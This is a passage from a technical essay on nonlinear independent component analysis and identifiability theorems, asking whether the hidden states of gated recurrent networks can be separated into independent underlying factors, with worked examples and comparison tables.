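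Features that equal the sources can therefore reach the best score. The harder part is to show that features which mix the sources cannot.

Let y be the learned features at time t and y′ those at time t − 1, and write the sources as functions of the features, sᵢ = vᵢ(y). Differentiate both expressions for r, once with respect to a present feature yⱼ and once with respect to a different past feature y′ₖ. The first expression gives zero, because it contains no term with both. The second must then also be zero:

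Σᵢ cᵢ(sᵢ, s′ᵢ) · ∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ (at y) · ∂vᵢ/∂yₖ (at y′) = 0.

Here cᵢ is the cross-derivative of log p(sᵢ(t), sᵢ(t−1)) with respect to the present and past values of the source. It is zero everywhere if the two values are independent. If the features mix the sources, some terms in the sum are nonzero, so they have to cancel for every combination of present and past values.

Gaussian sources can do this. For a Gaussian source with unit variance and one-step autocorrelation ρ, c equals ρ/(1 − ρ²) everywhere. If two sources have the same ρ, the terms cancel for any rotation. If their autocorrelations are 0.9 and 0.5, the values of c are 4.74 and 0.67, and the terms cancel only for rotations by a multiple of 90 degrees. This agrees with the result for delayed covariances in the linear case.

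For non-Gaussian sources, c usually varies with the source's values. Take s(t) = 0.9s(t−1) + n(t), where the density of the random input n is proportional to 1/cosh(n). Then c = 0.9/cosh²(n), which is 0.9 when n is zero and falls towards zero as n moves away from it. If the terms of a mixture cancel at one pair of values, they will not cancel at others, even if both sources follow the same law.

The theorem makes two assumptions about temporal dependence. First, c must not be zero anywhere, which is called uniform dependence. Second, roughly, c must not equal a constant times a(s)·a(s′) for a single function a, as it does for Gaussian processes and their one-dimensional distortions. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) corrects the original definition of this second condition and shows that the two conditions together are a special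 case of a weaker one. If both hold, the features are the sources, apart from their order and an invertible one-dimensional distortion of each. If the sources are Gaussian, the method still undoes the nonlinear part of the mixing and leaves a linear mixture, which the linear methods can then separate.

This theorem describes what a network learns, but it covers only networks trained on this task with this restricted score. It also assumes that training reaches the best possible solution, and Hyvärinen and colleagues' review of nonlinear ICA notes that networks often get stuck in a worse one. An analyst could instead apply the method to an existing network by training a second network on pairs of its hidden states. This would require the factors to have independent histories and the mapping from factors to hidden units to be invertible.

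### Segments, labels and other side information

Time-contrastive learning, in which a network is trained to identify which segment of a recording each data point came from, uses changes in the sources' distributions instead of their memory. It assumes that within each segment, the log density of each source is a fixed function plus a weighted sum of other fixed functions, with weights that depend on the segment. For a zero-mean Gaussian source whose variance changes between segments, the only weighted function is s². The network's features are then linear mixtures of s₁², s₂² and so on. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016) proposes then applying linear ICA to separate them, which leaves distortions such as the square.

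Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner put both methods into one framework. In their model the sources need only be independent given an observed auxiliary variable u, such as the previous observation, a segment number, a class label or the sound that goes with a video. The network learns to tell true pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u comes from another data point.

The main condition is called variability. At any point s, the slopes and curvatures of log p(sᵢ | u) for the n sources form a list of 2n numbers, which changes with u. There must be 2n + 1 values of u for which the differences between the first list and each of the others are linearly independent. Loosely, u has to change both the slope and the curvature for every source, and these changes must not be in step with one another.

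If u only shifts the means of Gaussian sources with unit variance, the curvature is −1 for every value of u. At most n of the differences can then be independent, so the condition fails. A companion theorem covers such simple cases, provided that u shifts the means in enough independent ways. It guarantees recovery of the sources only up to an unknown matrix, a property called linear identifiability.

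The auxiliary variable u also has to add information that the current observation x doesn't contain, so the analyst can't compute it from x. For example, if x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and u = x₁, then u and s₁ together determine s₂, so the sources are dependent given u.

The identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE, applies the same idea to the models that Locatello and colleagues tested. The distribution of the latent variables depends on u, which removes the freedom to rotate them. Unlike the contrastive methods, the iVAE models noise in the observations. But it maximizes an approximation to the likelihood, so according to the review of nonlinear ICA, it is unlikely to converge to exactly the right answer even with unlimited data.

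### Sources that influence one another

In permutation-contrastive learning, each source evolves independently of the others, but many of the factors one would hope to find in a hidden state influence each other. For example, the position of a moving object depends on its earlier velocity, and the velocity may depend on the position if the object hangs from a spring.

A small model shows what can still be independent:

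z₁(t) = 0.9z₁(t−1) + s₁(t)

z₂(t) = 0.5z₂(t−1) + 0.4z₁(t−1) + s₂(t)

The letter z now stands for the states to be recovered, and s for the random noise that enters at each step. The independence assumption applies to the two noise terms rather than the states, and each noise term has unit variance. Because z₁ feeds into z₂, the two states have a correlation of 0.72, so a search for independent components of the observations would not recover them. But once the previous states are known, the only uncertainty in z₁(t) comes from s₁(t), and the only uncertainty in z₂(t) comes from s₂(t), so the states are independent given the past.

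Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Latent State Transitions in Non-Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove a theorem for the general case. There are K states. They produce the observations through x(t) = g(z(t)), where g is unknown, and evolve through z(t) = f(z(t−1), s(t)), where f is also unknown. An auxiliary variable u affects the distribution of the noise. It can be a label for the regime in which the data arose, or the previous noise value, which need not be observed. The assumptions are these:

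1. Different states always give different observations. In addition, the previous and current states together determine the noise, so that the map from (s(t), z(t−1)) to (z(t), z(t−1)) is invertible.
2. The K noise terms are independent given u, and each state has its own: zₖ(t) depends on the previous states and on sₖ(t), but on no other noise term.
3. The distribution of the states, given the previous states, varies sufficiently with u. Let ηₖ be the log density of zₖ(t) given z(t−1) and u. At every state, the 2K numbers ∂²ηₖ/∂zₖ∂u and ∂³ηₖ/∂zₖ²∂u must form linearly independent lists at some 2K values of u.
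4. The distribution of the noise varies sufficiently with u in the same sense.

In an earlier version of the work, *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems*, Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues (2024) also state that the current noise must be independent of the previous state once u is known.

Suppose a learned model satisfies the same structural assumptions as the true model and gives the observations the same distribution. Under the first three assumptions, its states match the true states up to order and an invertible one-dimensional distortion of each. With the fourth assumption, the same holds for the noise, and the learned transition function equals the true one up to the reordering and distortions. The result about the transition function is new, as earlier theorems for interacting states identified the states but not this function.

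The first part of the proof resembles the argument for permutation-contrastive learning. Let ẑ be the learned states. Because both models map states to observations without collisions, z = h(ẑ) for some invertible h. Changing variables in the densities gives

Σₖ η̂ₖ(ẑₖ, u) = Σₖ ηₖ(hₖ(ẑ), u) + log |det J(ẑ)|,

where J is the matrix of first derivatives of h. Differentiate with respect to two different learned states, ẑᵢ and ẑⱼ. The left side vanishes, because each of its terms involves only one learned state. Then differentiate with respect to u. The determinant vanishes too, because h does not depend on u. What remains is

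Σₖ [∂³ηₖ/∂zₖ²∂u · (∂hₖ/∂ẑᵢ)(∂hₖ/∂ẑⱼ) + ∂²ηₖ/∂zₖ∂u · ∂²hₖ/∂ẑᵢ∂ẑⱼ] = 0.

At any point, this is an equation in 2K unknowns, the products and second derivatives of h. The coefficients change with u, but the unknowns do not. The third assumption gives 2K linearly independent equations, so every unknown is zero. No hₖ can therefore have a nonzero slope in two learned states at once, so each true state is a function of a single learned state. The same argument applied to the noise proves the second part.

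### How demanding the assumptions are

Hızlı and colleagues illustrate the assumptions with a video of a cart balancing a pole. The states are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The noise is the wind, and the regimes are different wind conditions. If the wind is the same in every regime, the variability assumptions fail.

Differences in the wind's strength alone would not be enough. If the gusts are Gaussian with mean zero and only their variance changes, then at any given noise value the slope and curvature of the log density change in proportion, so the lists of 2K numbers span only K dimensions and the fourth assumption fails. Regimes that also differ in the average force of the wind can satisfy it.

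The second assumption is harder to meet in this example. Each of the four states needs its own random input, but a gust pushes on the cart and the pole at once. And if the next position follows exactly from the current position and velocity, it has no random input. The position's noise term then has no effect, so the two states do not determine it, and the first assumption fails as well. Mechanical systems often have these problems. An engineer might add a little independent noise to every state to make the model fit, but the theorem would then apply to the modified system.

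Hızlı and colleagues built a variational autoencoder based on the theorem, with a separate network for each state's transition, and report almost perfect recovery of the states in controlled tests. They gave the model the regime labels. When u is the previous noise value, no labels are needed, but the noise must be correlated over time.

### Using the past itself as the auxiliary variable

In *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2022) show that interacting states can be identifiable in a single, unchanging environment. Their theorem replaces u with the previous state. The current states must again be independent of one another given the previous ones, and the mixing must be invertible. The variability condition now concerns how the slope and curvature of each state's log density change with the previous states.

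Additive Gaussian noise does not satisfy this condition. If z(t) = q(z(t−1)) + ε(t) and ε is Gaussian with a fixed variance, the past shifts the mean of each state but never changes the curvature of its log density. Yao and colleagues prove that, once each state is rescaled so that its noise has unit variance, the states are identifiable at best up to a rotation. As in linear ICA, independent Gaussian noise terms of equal variance remain independent after a rotation.

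If we allow the sources to interact, we may no longer be able to identify them. For example, two states might each follow z(t) = r(z(t−1)) + ε(t), with the same nonlinear function r and Gaussian noise of the same variance. If we assume that the states have independent histories, permutation-contrastive learning can separate them, because a nonlinear r is enough to break the rotational symmetry. If we allow interactions, rotating the states by 45 degrees gives an equally valid description of the same data, because the model permits the rotated states to influence each other.

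The states become identifiable when the amount of noise in each depends on the past in a sufficiently varied way, because the past then changes the curvature too. The states of a linear system are also identifiable if each depends on at least one previous state and the noise has a density proportional to exp(−λ|ε|^β), with β above 2 but not equal to 3. Such noise has thinner tails than a Gaussian.

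In simulations where the noise level depended on the past, Yao and colleagues' method reached an MCC of 0.95, while permutation-contrastive learning, which assumes independent sources, reached 0.52. A β-VAE, one of the methods in Locatello and colleagues' study, reached 0.35. Yao and colleagues generated the data to satisfy their theorem, so these simulations test the method but not how often the theorem's assumptions hold. The Kalman VAE, which has no such theorem, scored 0.83, but correlated factors inflate the MCC, so that score does not show that the model nearly separated the states.

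Yao and colleagues name one basic limitation, the assumption that states influence each other only from one step to the next, not within a step. Whether this holds can depend on the sampling rate. If one ball strikes another and the camera records one frame per second, both velocities change between two frames, and the noise terms no longer capture the two changes separately.

### A decoder made of flat pieces

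The theorems so far rely on differentiating densities, so they require smooth functions. They also require that the observations determine the sources. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) drops both requirements, and uses no labels or temporal structure, by assuming more about the form of the model. The latent variables follow a Gaussian mixture, whose density is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves. The decoder, which maps the latent variables to observations, is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the latent space into regions with flat boundaries and applies a different matrix and shift in each. Networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, compute functions of this kind.

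A decoder f with one latent variable z illustrates the argument. The latent variable follows a Gaussian mixture, and f(z) = z when z is negative and 2z when z is positive. Among negative observations, the density is that of the original mixture. Among positive observations, it is that of a stretched copy whose clusters have twice the mean and twice the standard deviation. The density of a Gaussian mixture on any interval, however short, determines all its clusters. An analyst with unlimited data could therefore recover both mixtures exactly, including the positive part of the original and the negative part of the copy, which are never observed.

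Wu's first theorem shows that the distribution of the latent variables can be recovered up to one affine map, meaning a matrix and a shift, under two conditions. First, no two combinations of a cluster and a piece of the decoder can produce the same Gaussian in the observations. Second, the space of observations must contain at least one boundary where exactly one piece of the decoder stops contributing, or exactly one starts. At such a boundary the analyst can tell which Gaussians belong to that piece.

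The boundary condition can fail for a simple fold. Let the decoder be f(z) = |z|, and let the latent variable have two clusters of equal width, centred at 1 and 3. Every positive observation can come from either piece of the decoder, and both pieces end at zero. If the second cluster were centred at −3 instead, the observations would have the same distribution. But the clusters would be four units apart instead of two, and an affine map that keeps their width cannot change the distance between them.

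Recovering the decoder as well requires each piece to have its own boundary and the identity to be the only affine map that leaves the latent mixture unchanged. Two identical clusters would violate the second condition, because swapping them would leave the mixture unchanged. Wu regards this condition as a weaker form of the variability assumption, with clusters in place of segments. Two clusters are generically enough, whereas the iVAE needs more than 2d labelled groups for Gaussian latent variables of dimension d.

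These steps work even if different latent values can produce the same observation and the latent variables are dependent. The mixing needs to be invertible only if one wants to recover the latent value behind a particular observation. Recovering the individual factors requires independence. If the latent variables are independent within each cluster, in both the learned and true models, and a further technical condition holds, the unknown matrix can only reorder and rescale them. Without independence, the result is linear identifiability.

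The conditions can hold by too narrow a margin to be of much use. In a one-dimensional example, Wu varied how close the mixture was to having a symmetry. A statistical test needed 29 samples to tell the true decoder from a competitor when the margin was 0.64, but 29,211 when it was 0.02. The theorem also requires as many observed variables as latent ones, and an invertible matrix in every piece. The second requirement excludes any ReLU network with so many units switched off that some change in the latent variables has no effect on its output.

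### Other models

Several related models lie between the ones above. Hidden Markov nonlinear ICA does not need known segments. It assumes that an unobserved regime switches at random and that the next regime depends only on the current one. Structured nonlinear ICA combines such switching with memory in each source. Independent innovation analysis lets the next observation depend in any invertible way on the previous observation and on fresh random inputs, called innovations, which it recovers. The table compares these models with the theorems for interacting states and with Wu's result.

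| Model | What must be independent | Other main assumptions | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov nonlinear ICA | Sources, given the regime | Unobserved regimes that follow a Markov chain | Sources and regimes |
| Structured nonlinear ICA | Sources | Memory in each source, with changing noise levels | Sources, even from noisy observations |
| Independent innovation analysis | Innovations | Dynamics act directly on the observations | Innovations |
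| Yao and colleagues | States, given the previous states | The past changes the slope and curvature of the states' log densities in linearly independent ways | States |
| Hızlı and colleagues | Noise, given the regime or the previous noise | One noise term per state; sufficient variability | States, noise and transition function |
| Wu | Nothing for recovery up to an affine map; latent variables within each cluster for separate factors | Gaussian mixture and piecewise-affine decoder | Latent distribution and decoder |

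## Which of these assumptions does a gated recurrent network break?

When ICA is applied to a trained network's hidden states, the mixing includes everything the network has computed since the sequence began. Gates make this mixing nonlinear. They can also make two hidden units dependent when the sources behind them are independent, which can make linear ICA give a wrong answer.

### How gated units update

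From here on, z and u stand for a gate and a candidate value, as is usual for gated networks. Up to a change of letters, the GRU equations in *Orthogonal Gated Recurrent Unit with Neumann-Cayley Transformation* (2022) are:

zₜ = σ(W_z xₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)

rₜ = σ(W_r xₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + b_r)

uₜ = tanh(W_h xₜ + U_h (rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b_h)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

Here σ is the logistic function, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices W and U and the vectors b are learned. The update gate zₜ sets how far each unit moves from its old value toward the candidate uₜ. If a unit holds 0.5, its candidate is −1 and its gate is 0.2, the new value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2. The reset gate rₜ scales the old state before it enters the formula for the candidate.

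The LSTM keeps its long-term memory in a separate cell cₜ. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, write its update as

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ and hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ).

The candidate c̃ₜ is again the tanh of a weighted sum of the input and the old hidden state. The forget gate f, input gate i and output gate o have the same form as zₜ, each with its own weights. *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) lists four differences between the LSTM and the GRU. The GRU ties the forget and input gates together, so their values add up to 1, and it scales the old state inside the candidate. It has neither the final tanh nor the output gate.

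### From a fixed sum to a gated one

A linear recurrent network computes hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ. If it starts at zero, repeated substitution gives

h_T = Bx_T + ABx_{T−1} + … + A^{T−1}Bx₁.

A fixed matrix multiplies each past input, so for sequences of the same length the hidden state is a linear mixture of the inputs. Suppose two units receive the same scalar input, and one keeps 0.9 of its old value at each step while the other keeps 0.5. After two steps, their values are 0.9x₁ + x₂ and 0.5x₁ + x₂. If the two inputs are independent and non-Gaussian, linear ICA can recover both from a large sample of such hidden states.

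The same substitution in a GRU gives

h_T = Σⱼ zⱼ ⊙ uⱼ ⊙ Πₖ₌ⱼ₊₁ᵀ (1 − zₖ).

The candidate from step j enters the hidden state with weight zⱼ, and each later step k keeps a fraction 1 − zₖ of it. If a unit's gate is 0.5 at three steps in a row, the three candidates have weights 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. If the third input raises the gate to 0.9, the weights become 0.025, 0.05 and 0.9. The first candidate now has a fifth of its previous weight, although the first input has not changed.

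Levy and colleagues derive the corresponding sum for the LSTM, where each weight is an input gate multiplied by all later forget gates. They point out that these weights can add up to as much as the sequence length, whereas a GRU computes a weighted average.

Gates that don't depend on the data don't cause this problem, even if they change from step to step, because each candidate then has the same weight in every sequence. Trained networks can learn such gates. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat random tokens. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates closed at particular positions, in the same pattern for all inputs.

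If the gates do depend on the data, it matters what they depend on. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Gate Look?*, compare gates that use only the current input with gates that use only the previous state. With input gates, once we fix the input sequence, each update multiplies the old state by a known number and adds another. People often call such networks linear for this reason, but they are linear in the state and not in the inputs. With a scalar input and a gate g(x), two steps give

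h₂ = (1 − g(x₂)) g(x₁) x₁ + g(x₂) x₂,

which multiplies a function of one input by a function of the other.

With state gates, the update is not linear in the old state either. Zattra and colleagues prove that this changes what a network can compute. In their task, when a trigger reappears, the network must recall which token followed it before. A single-unit state-gated network can do this for any vocabulary and sequence length, but a stable single-unit input-gated network cannot, even for three tokens and five steps. A GRU's gates depend on both the input and the state.

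The candidates are a second source of nonlinearity, because uⱼ depends on the state at step j − 1 and therefore on all earlier inputs. Levy and colleagues tested how much LSTMs need this dependence. On a standard language-modelling benchmark, a normal LSTM had a perplexity of 83.9 (roughly, the number of equally likely next words, so lower is better). With candidates that were a linear function of the current input alone, the perplexity was 80.5. When the gates also ignored the hidden state, it was 83.3, but without gates it was 140.9. This suggests that most of the LSTM's performance on this task comes from the gated sum. However, they trained each variant separately, so the candidates of a normal LSTM may still mix in earlier inputs.

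### Two independent sources behind one gate

Let two GRU units start at zero, and let their candidates be s₁ and s₂, which are independent and uniform with unit variance. (Shrinking them to fit the range of tanh would not change the correlations below.) A third input, independent of both, is −1 or +1 with equal chance. Both units give it a gate weight of 1.39, which makes their gate z equal to 0.2 or 0.8. After one step,

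h₁ = zs₁ and h₂ = zs₂.

The units are uncorrelated, because the sign of s₁ doesn't help predict s₂. But they are dependent, even though the sources are independent. If h₁ is far from zero, the gate was probably 0.8, so h₂ is probably far from zero too. The covariance of h₁² and h₂² is the variance of z², which is 0.09, since z² is either 0.04 or 0.64. Each squared unit has a variance of 0.254, so the squares have a correlation of about 0.35.

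The covariance matrix is already a multiple of the identity, so ICA only has to choose a rotation. The table shows what an analyst would find at three angles.

| Rotation | Excess kurtosis with a constant gate | Excess kurtosis with the shared gate | Correlation of squares with the shared gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 29° | −0.77 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 45° | −0.60 | 1.27 | −0.09 |

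With a constant gate, kurtosis is farthest from zero at the correct angle, as it was for two uniform sources earlier. With the shared gate, it is farthest from zero at 45 degrees, where each output mixes both sources equally. Choosing the angle at which the outputs' squares are uncorrelated gives about 29 degrees, which is also wrong. No rotation makes the outputs fully independent. At 29 degrees, for example, the cube of one output still correlates with the other.

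The original axes leave a trace in the data, since the hidden states fill a large square with a smaller, denser square inside it, and the sides of both are parallel to the unit axes. However, using independence to find those axes fails.

An analyst who records the gates can avoid the problem here by keeping only the states for which the gate was 0.8. The units are independent among these states, and ordinary ICA works. The gate then serves as an auxiliary variable of the kind Hyvärinen and colleagues describe. Comparing variances between the two gate values would not help, because the gate scales both variances by the same factor. Sorting by gate value becomes impractical after many steps, because few hidden states share the same history of gate values.

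Even with labels, the best linear probe for s₁ reaches an R² of only 0.74, because h₁ = 0.2 could mean s₁ = 1 with the gate at 0.2 or s₁ = 0.25 with the gate at 0.8.

Some networks share gates by design. In the sequence model Mamba-2, according to *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), one number per step sets how much all the coordinates in a block of the state retain, so the old state changes in length but not in direction. Each unit of a GRU has its own gates, but all the gates depend on the same input and previous state, so they will usually be correlated. If the two gates in the example were independent, h₁ and h₂ would be independent too.

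### The assumptions one by one

The table shows how the main assumptions apply to a GRU trained to predict its next input. The middle column covers the theorem as an account of what the network learns, and the last column covers it as a guarantee for an analyst who unmixes the hidden states.

| Assumption | Account of learning | Guarantee for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | May hold for the sources; no counterpart in the training objective | May hold for the inputs; usually fails for the units after linear unmixing |
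| Form of the mixing | A matter of the data, not of the network | Linear form fails if gates vary with the data |
| Invertibility | Fails if one input does not reveal all the sources | Fails in general |
| Number of sources | Fails if the numbers of units and factors differ | Fails for long sequences |
| Stationarity | A matter of the data | Fails if the analyst pools early and late steps |
| Matching the data distribution | Holds for a perfect predictor, but without latent sources | Depends on the analyst's model, not on training |

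ICA theorems assume that the sources are independent, and ICA methods then impose independence on their outputs. Permutation-contrastive learning, for example, compares each feature only with its own past. Ordinary prediction training has no such restriction and does not otherwise require hidden units to be independent. Csordás and colleagues drew their tokens at random, so the sources were independent, but they computed the loss only on the repeated tokens. Prediction loss depends on the hidden state only through the outputs, so two networks that make the same predictions have the same loss, even if only one of them has independent units.

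The shared-gate example breaks one of the linear theorem's assumptions, and which one depends on what we call the sources. If the sources are s₁, s₂ and the input that sets the gate, they are independent but the mixing is nonlinear. If the sources are zs₁ and zs₂, the mixing is linear but the sources are dependent.

The nonlinear theorems allow any smooth, invertible mixing, but it must be the same function for every sample. In a gated recurrent network, the function from inputs to hidden state differs between step 3 and step 10 because the later state depends on more inputs. An analyst can avoid this by taking all hidden states from the same step. A similar mismatch arises when we treat the theorems as an account of learning. In permutation-contrastive learning, the features at time t depend only on the observation at time t, but a GRU's hidden state also depends on all earlier observations.

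A gated recurrent network can break the invertibility assumption because its gates let it discard old values. If a unit's update gate is 0.9 for five steps, only a hundred-thousandth of its old value remains. With a constant gate, one could still recover the old value in principle, but not with realistic noise or limited numerical precision. If the gate depends on the state, recovery can be impossible even in principle. For example, if a unit's gate is σ(10h) and its candidate is 0, old values of 0.10 and 0.16 both become about 0.027.

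The mapping from the world's state to the observation can also fail to be invertible. A single video frame shows a ball's position but not its speed, so no function of one frame recovers both. Memory helps with such problems, so the tasks that most need a recurrent network may be those to which theorems that assume x(t) = f(s(t)) with an invertible f do not apply.

If each input is a source, the number of sources grows with the sequence while the number of units stays fixed. Jelassi and colleagues (2024), whom Zattra and colleagues cite, showed that a recurrent model needs memory in proportion to the sequence length to copy whole sequences. Linear readout can need still more capacity. Csordás and colleagues used sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. An exact linear readout of every symbol at every position in a nine-token sequence needs 9 × 29 = 261 dimensions, and their GRUs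 had between 48 and 1,024 units. If the sources are instead a few slowly changing factors, there are usually more units than factors. If the mixing is linear, an analyst can remove the empty directions first, but after nonlinear mixing the hidden states may lie on a curved surface.

Stationarity fails at the start of each sequence because the hidden state starts at zero. If a unit has a constant gate of 0.1 and its candidates are independent with unit variance, the variance of its state is 0.010 after one step and approaches 0.053. This breaks an assumption of permutation-contrastive learning, but not of linear ICA.

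Some newer theorems replace stationarity with other conditions. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that switch between regimes, where the chance of a switch depends on the latent state, similar to a gate that depends on the hidden state. It assumes, among other things, that regimes tend to persist in some region of the latent space, that a suitable history can reveal the current regime, and that every latent variable receives its own Gaussian noise at every step. The observations then determine the latent variables up to an affine map, and further conditions on how the noise levels differ between regimes reduce the remaining ambiguity to order and scale. A GRU does not meet the noise condition, because its previous state and current input determine its next state exactly.

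The last assumption is that the learned model matches the distribution of the data. A perfect next-input predictor meets this assumption, since multiplying its predictions along a sequence gives the probability of the sequence. But the theorems compare models that contain independent latent sources, and an ordinary recurrent predictor contains only a hidden state that it computes from the inputs. A network that classifies its inputs doesn't have to model their distribution.

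*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that, under standard conditions, models with the same behaviour have final-layer representations that differ only by an invertible affine map. Behaviour alone therefore constrains the hidden state without determining its axes.

### What a network's function fixes about its weights

In a linear recurrent network with output y = Ch, replacing A with TAT⁻¹, B with TB and C with CT⁻¹, for any invertible matrix T, changes the hidden state from h to Th but leaves the outputs the same for every input sequence. So every linear network with one factor per unit has an equivalent network with the skewed code, and both score the same under any prediction loss.

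An elementwise nonlinearity removes most of this freedom. Albertini and Sontag proved this for continuous-time networks in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993). If two of these networks have the same activation function, such as tanh, and respond identically to every input signal, then for almost all choices of weights they have the same number of units and the same weights, up to reordering the units and flipping their signs.

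A single unit shows why. Let its response to an input μ be c·tanh(bμ), and suppose that c′·tanh(b′μ) is the same for every μ. The first derivatives at zero give cb = c′b′, and the third derivatives give cb³ = c′b′³. If neither product is zero, then b² = b′², so the weights agree except perhaps in sign. If the unit were linear, its response would determine only the product cb. With several units, the transformation T must satisfy tanh(Tv) = T tanh(v) for every vector v, and only reorderings and sign flips of the units do this. A network with 10 units therefore has about 3.7 billion equivalent versions, none of which mixes two units.

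In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, the same two researchers prove a similar result for networks that update in discrete steps. Their model also lets each unit keep a constant fraction of its previous value. A GRU with constant update gates, no reset gate and no biases has this form once we rescale its units. The theorem does not cover gates that change with the input.

These theorems also require the two networks to agree on every sequence of real-valued inputs. A network trained on text with 30 symbols receives only 30 different input vectors, and many more pairs of networks may agree on sequences of those. Every unit must also affect the output. In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag show that their uniqueness result requires observability, meaning that for any two different initial states, some input sequence leads to different outputs.

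Large changes to a network's weights may have little effect on its performance on a task. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) trained tanh networks to store and replay a sequence, then removed groups of recurrent connections in a rotated coordinate system without retraining. In one network with 72 units, removing one group left replay accuracy at 1.00, while removing another reduced it to about 0.64. The first removal is harmless only on this task, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does mean that good performance on a task need not determine the weights, even approximately.

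### What is known for gated networks

Reordering the units of a GRU or an LSTM, along with all their weights, leaves the function unchanged. So does flipping a unit's sign. In a GRU, this means negating the weights that produce the unit's candidate and all the weights that read from the unit. The candidate then changes sign because tanh is odd, and the gates stay the same. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) mentions both symmetries for LSTMs.

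It is less clear whether there are others. No theorem like Albertini and Sontag's seems to exist for GRUs or LSTMs with gates that vary with the data. The closest result may be in *Realization Theory Of Recurrent Neural ODEs Using Polynomial System Embeddings* (Gonzalez, Defourneau and colleagues, 2022), which studies a continuous-time version of the LSTM. The paper gives conditions under which such a system has the smallest possible dimension for its function. This is a first step, but it does not prove that the system's weights are unique.

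Suppose a gated network's update is linear in the state, so that hₜ = Dₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ, where Dₜ is diagonal and contains the fraction that each unit keeps. A change of basis T turns Dₜ into TDₜT⁻¹, which must also be diagonal for the new network to have the same form. If all units share one gate, Dₜ is a multiple of the identity, so any invertible T is allowed, provided the weights into and out of the state can absorb the change. If two units keep 0.9 and 0.5, rotating them by 45 degrees gives nonzero entries off the diagonal, which separate gates cannot produce. If every pair of units has different gate values at some step, the only allowed changes of basis are reordering and rescaling the units. Linear ICA leaves the same ambiguity, but here the sources don't have to be independent.

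Allowing a more general form of update restores much of the freedom to choose coordinates. Rochau (2026) points out in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* that a change of coordinates that depends on the inputs so far can remove the gating from such an update. For separate gates, this means dividing each unit by the product of the fractions it has kept at each step. The new state never decays, and the outputs are the same if the readout multiplies the product back in. But writing to the state and reading from it may now require the whole input history. No single matrix converts the old hidden states into the new ones, so a probe that works on one network may fail on the other.

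### Unique weights can still mix the factors

Albertini and Sontag's identifiability theorems give conditions under which a network's behaviour determines its weights, which an analyst of a trained network already has. For ICA, the relevant conditions are those under which the distribution of the hidden states determines the sources.

Consider a tanh network with two units that receives two factors as its inputs. At the first step, its units are

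h₁ = tanh(s₁ + s₂) and h₂ = tanh(s₁ + 2s₂),

and its output is h₁ + h₂. With suitable recurrent weights, this network satisfies the conditions of the discrete-time theorem. Any other network of the same form that computes the same function must therefore have the same two units, apart from order and sign, and both of them respond to both factors. If the output at the first step is tanh(s₁) + tanh(s₂) instead, the theorem guarantees one unit per factor. The factors and inputs are the same in both cases, and only the target function differs.

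## Does training on prediction or classification make factors linearly readable?

Each hidden unit of a trained network can respond to several factors, as in the last example. This matters little if a weighted sum of the units recovers each factor. Training on prediction or classification can guarantee that such sums exist, even if the factors are not independent. A softmax readout computes its probabilities from weighted sums of the hidden units, so a network can match the correct probabilities only if the right sums are available. However, the factors remain mixed by an unknown matrix, and the guarantee covers only the part of the hidden state that the readout uses.

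### Networks that make the same predictions

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that if two networks make the same predictions and their outputs are varied enough, an invertible matrix converts the hidden states of one into those of the other. The proof does not depend on how a network computes its hidden state, so it covers LSTM language models as well as image classifiers.

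Let h(x) be the hidden state after the input sequence x, and let g(y) be the readout weights for symbol y. The network predicts

p(y | x) = exp(g(y)·h(x)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. When we divide the probabilities of two symbols, Z(x) cancels. The log-odds of symbol a against symbol b are therefore a weighted sum of the hidden units:

log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = (g(a) − g(b))·h(x).

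If a second network with hidden state h̃ and readout weights g̃ makes the same predictions, then for every input and every pair of symbols

(g(a) − g(b))·h(x) = (g̃(a) − g̃(b))·h̃(x).

Suppose both networks have M units. Choose M pairs of symbols and stack the difference vectors as the rows of two matrices, L and L̃, which gives L h(x) = L̃ h̃(x). If both matrices are invertible, then h(x) = L⁻¹L̃ h̃(x), with the same matrix L⁻¹L̃ for every input.

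Roeder and colleagues call the existence of such pairs the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 symbols, because K symbols give at most K − 1 independent differences.

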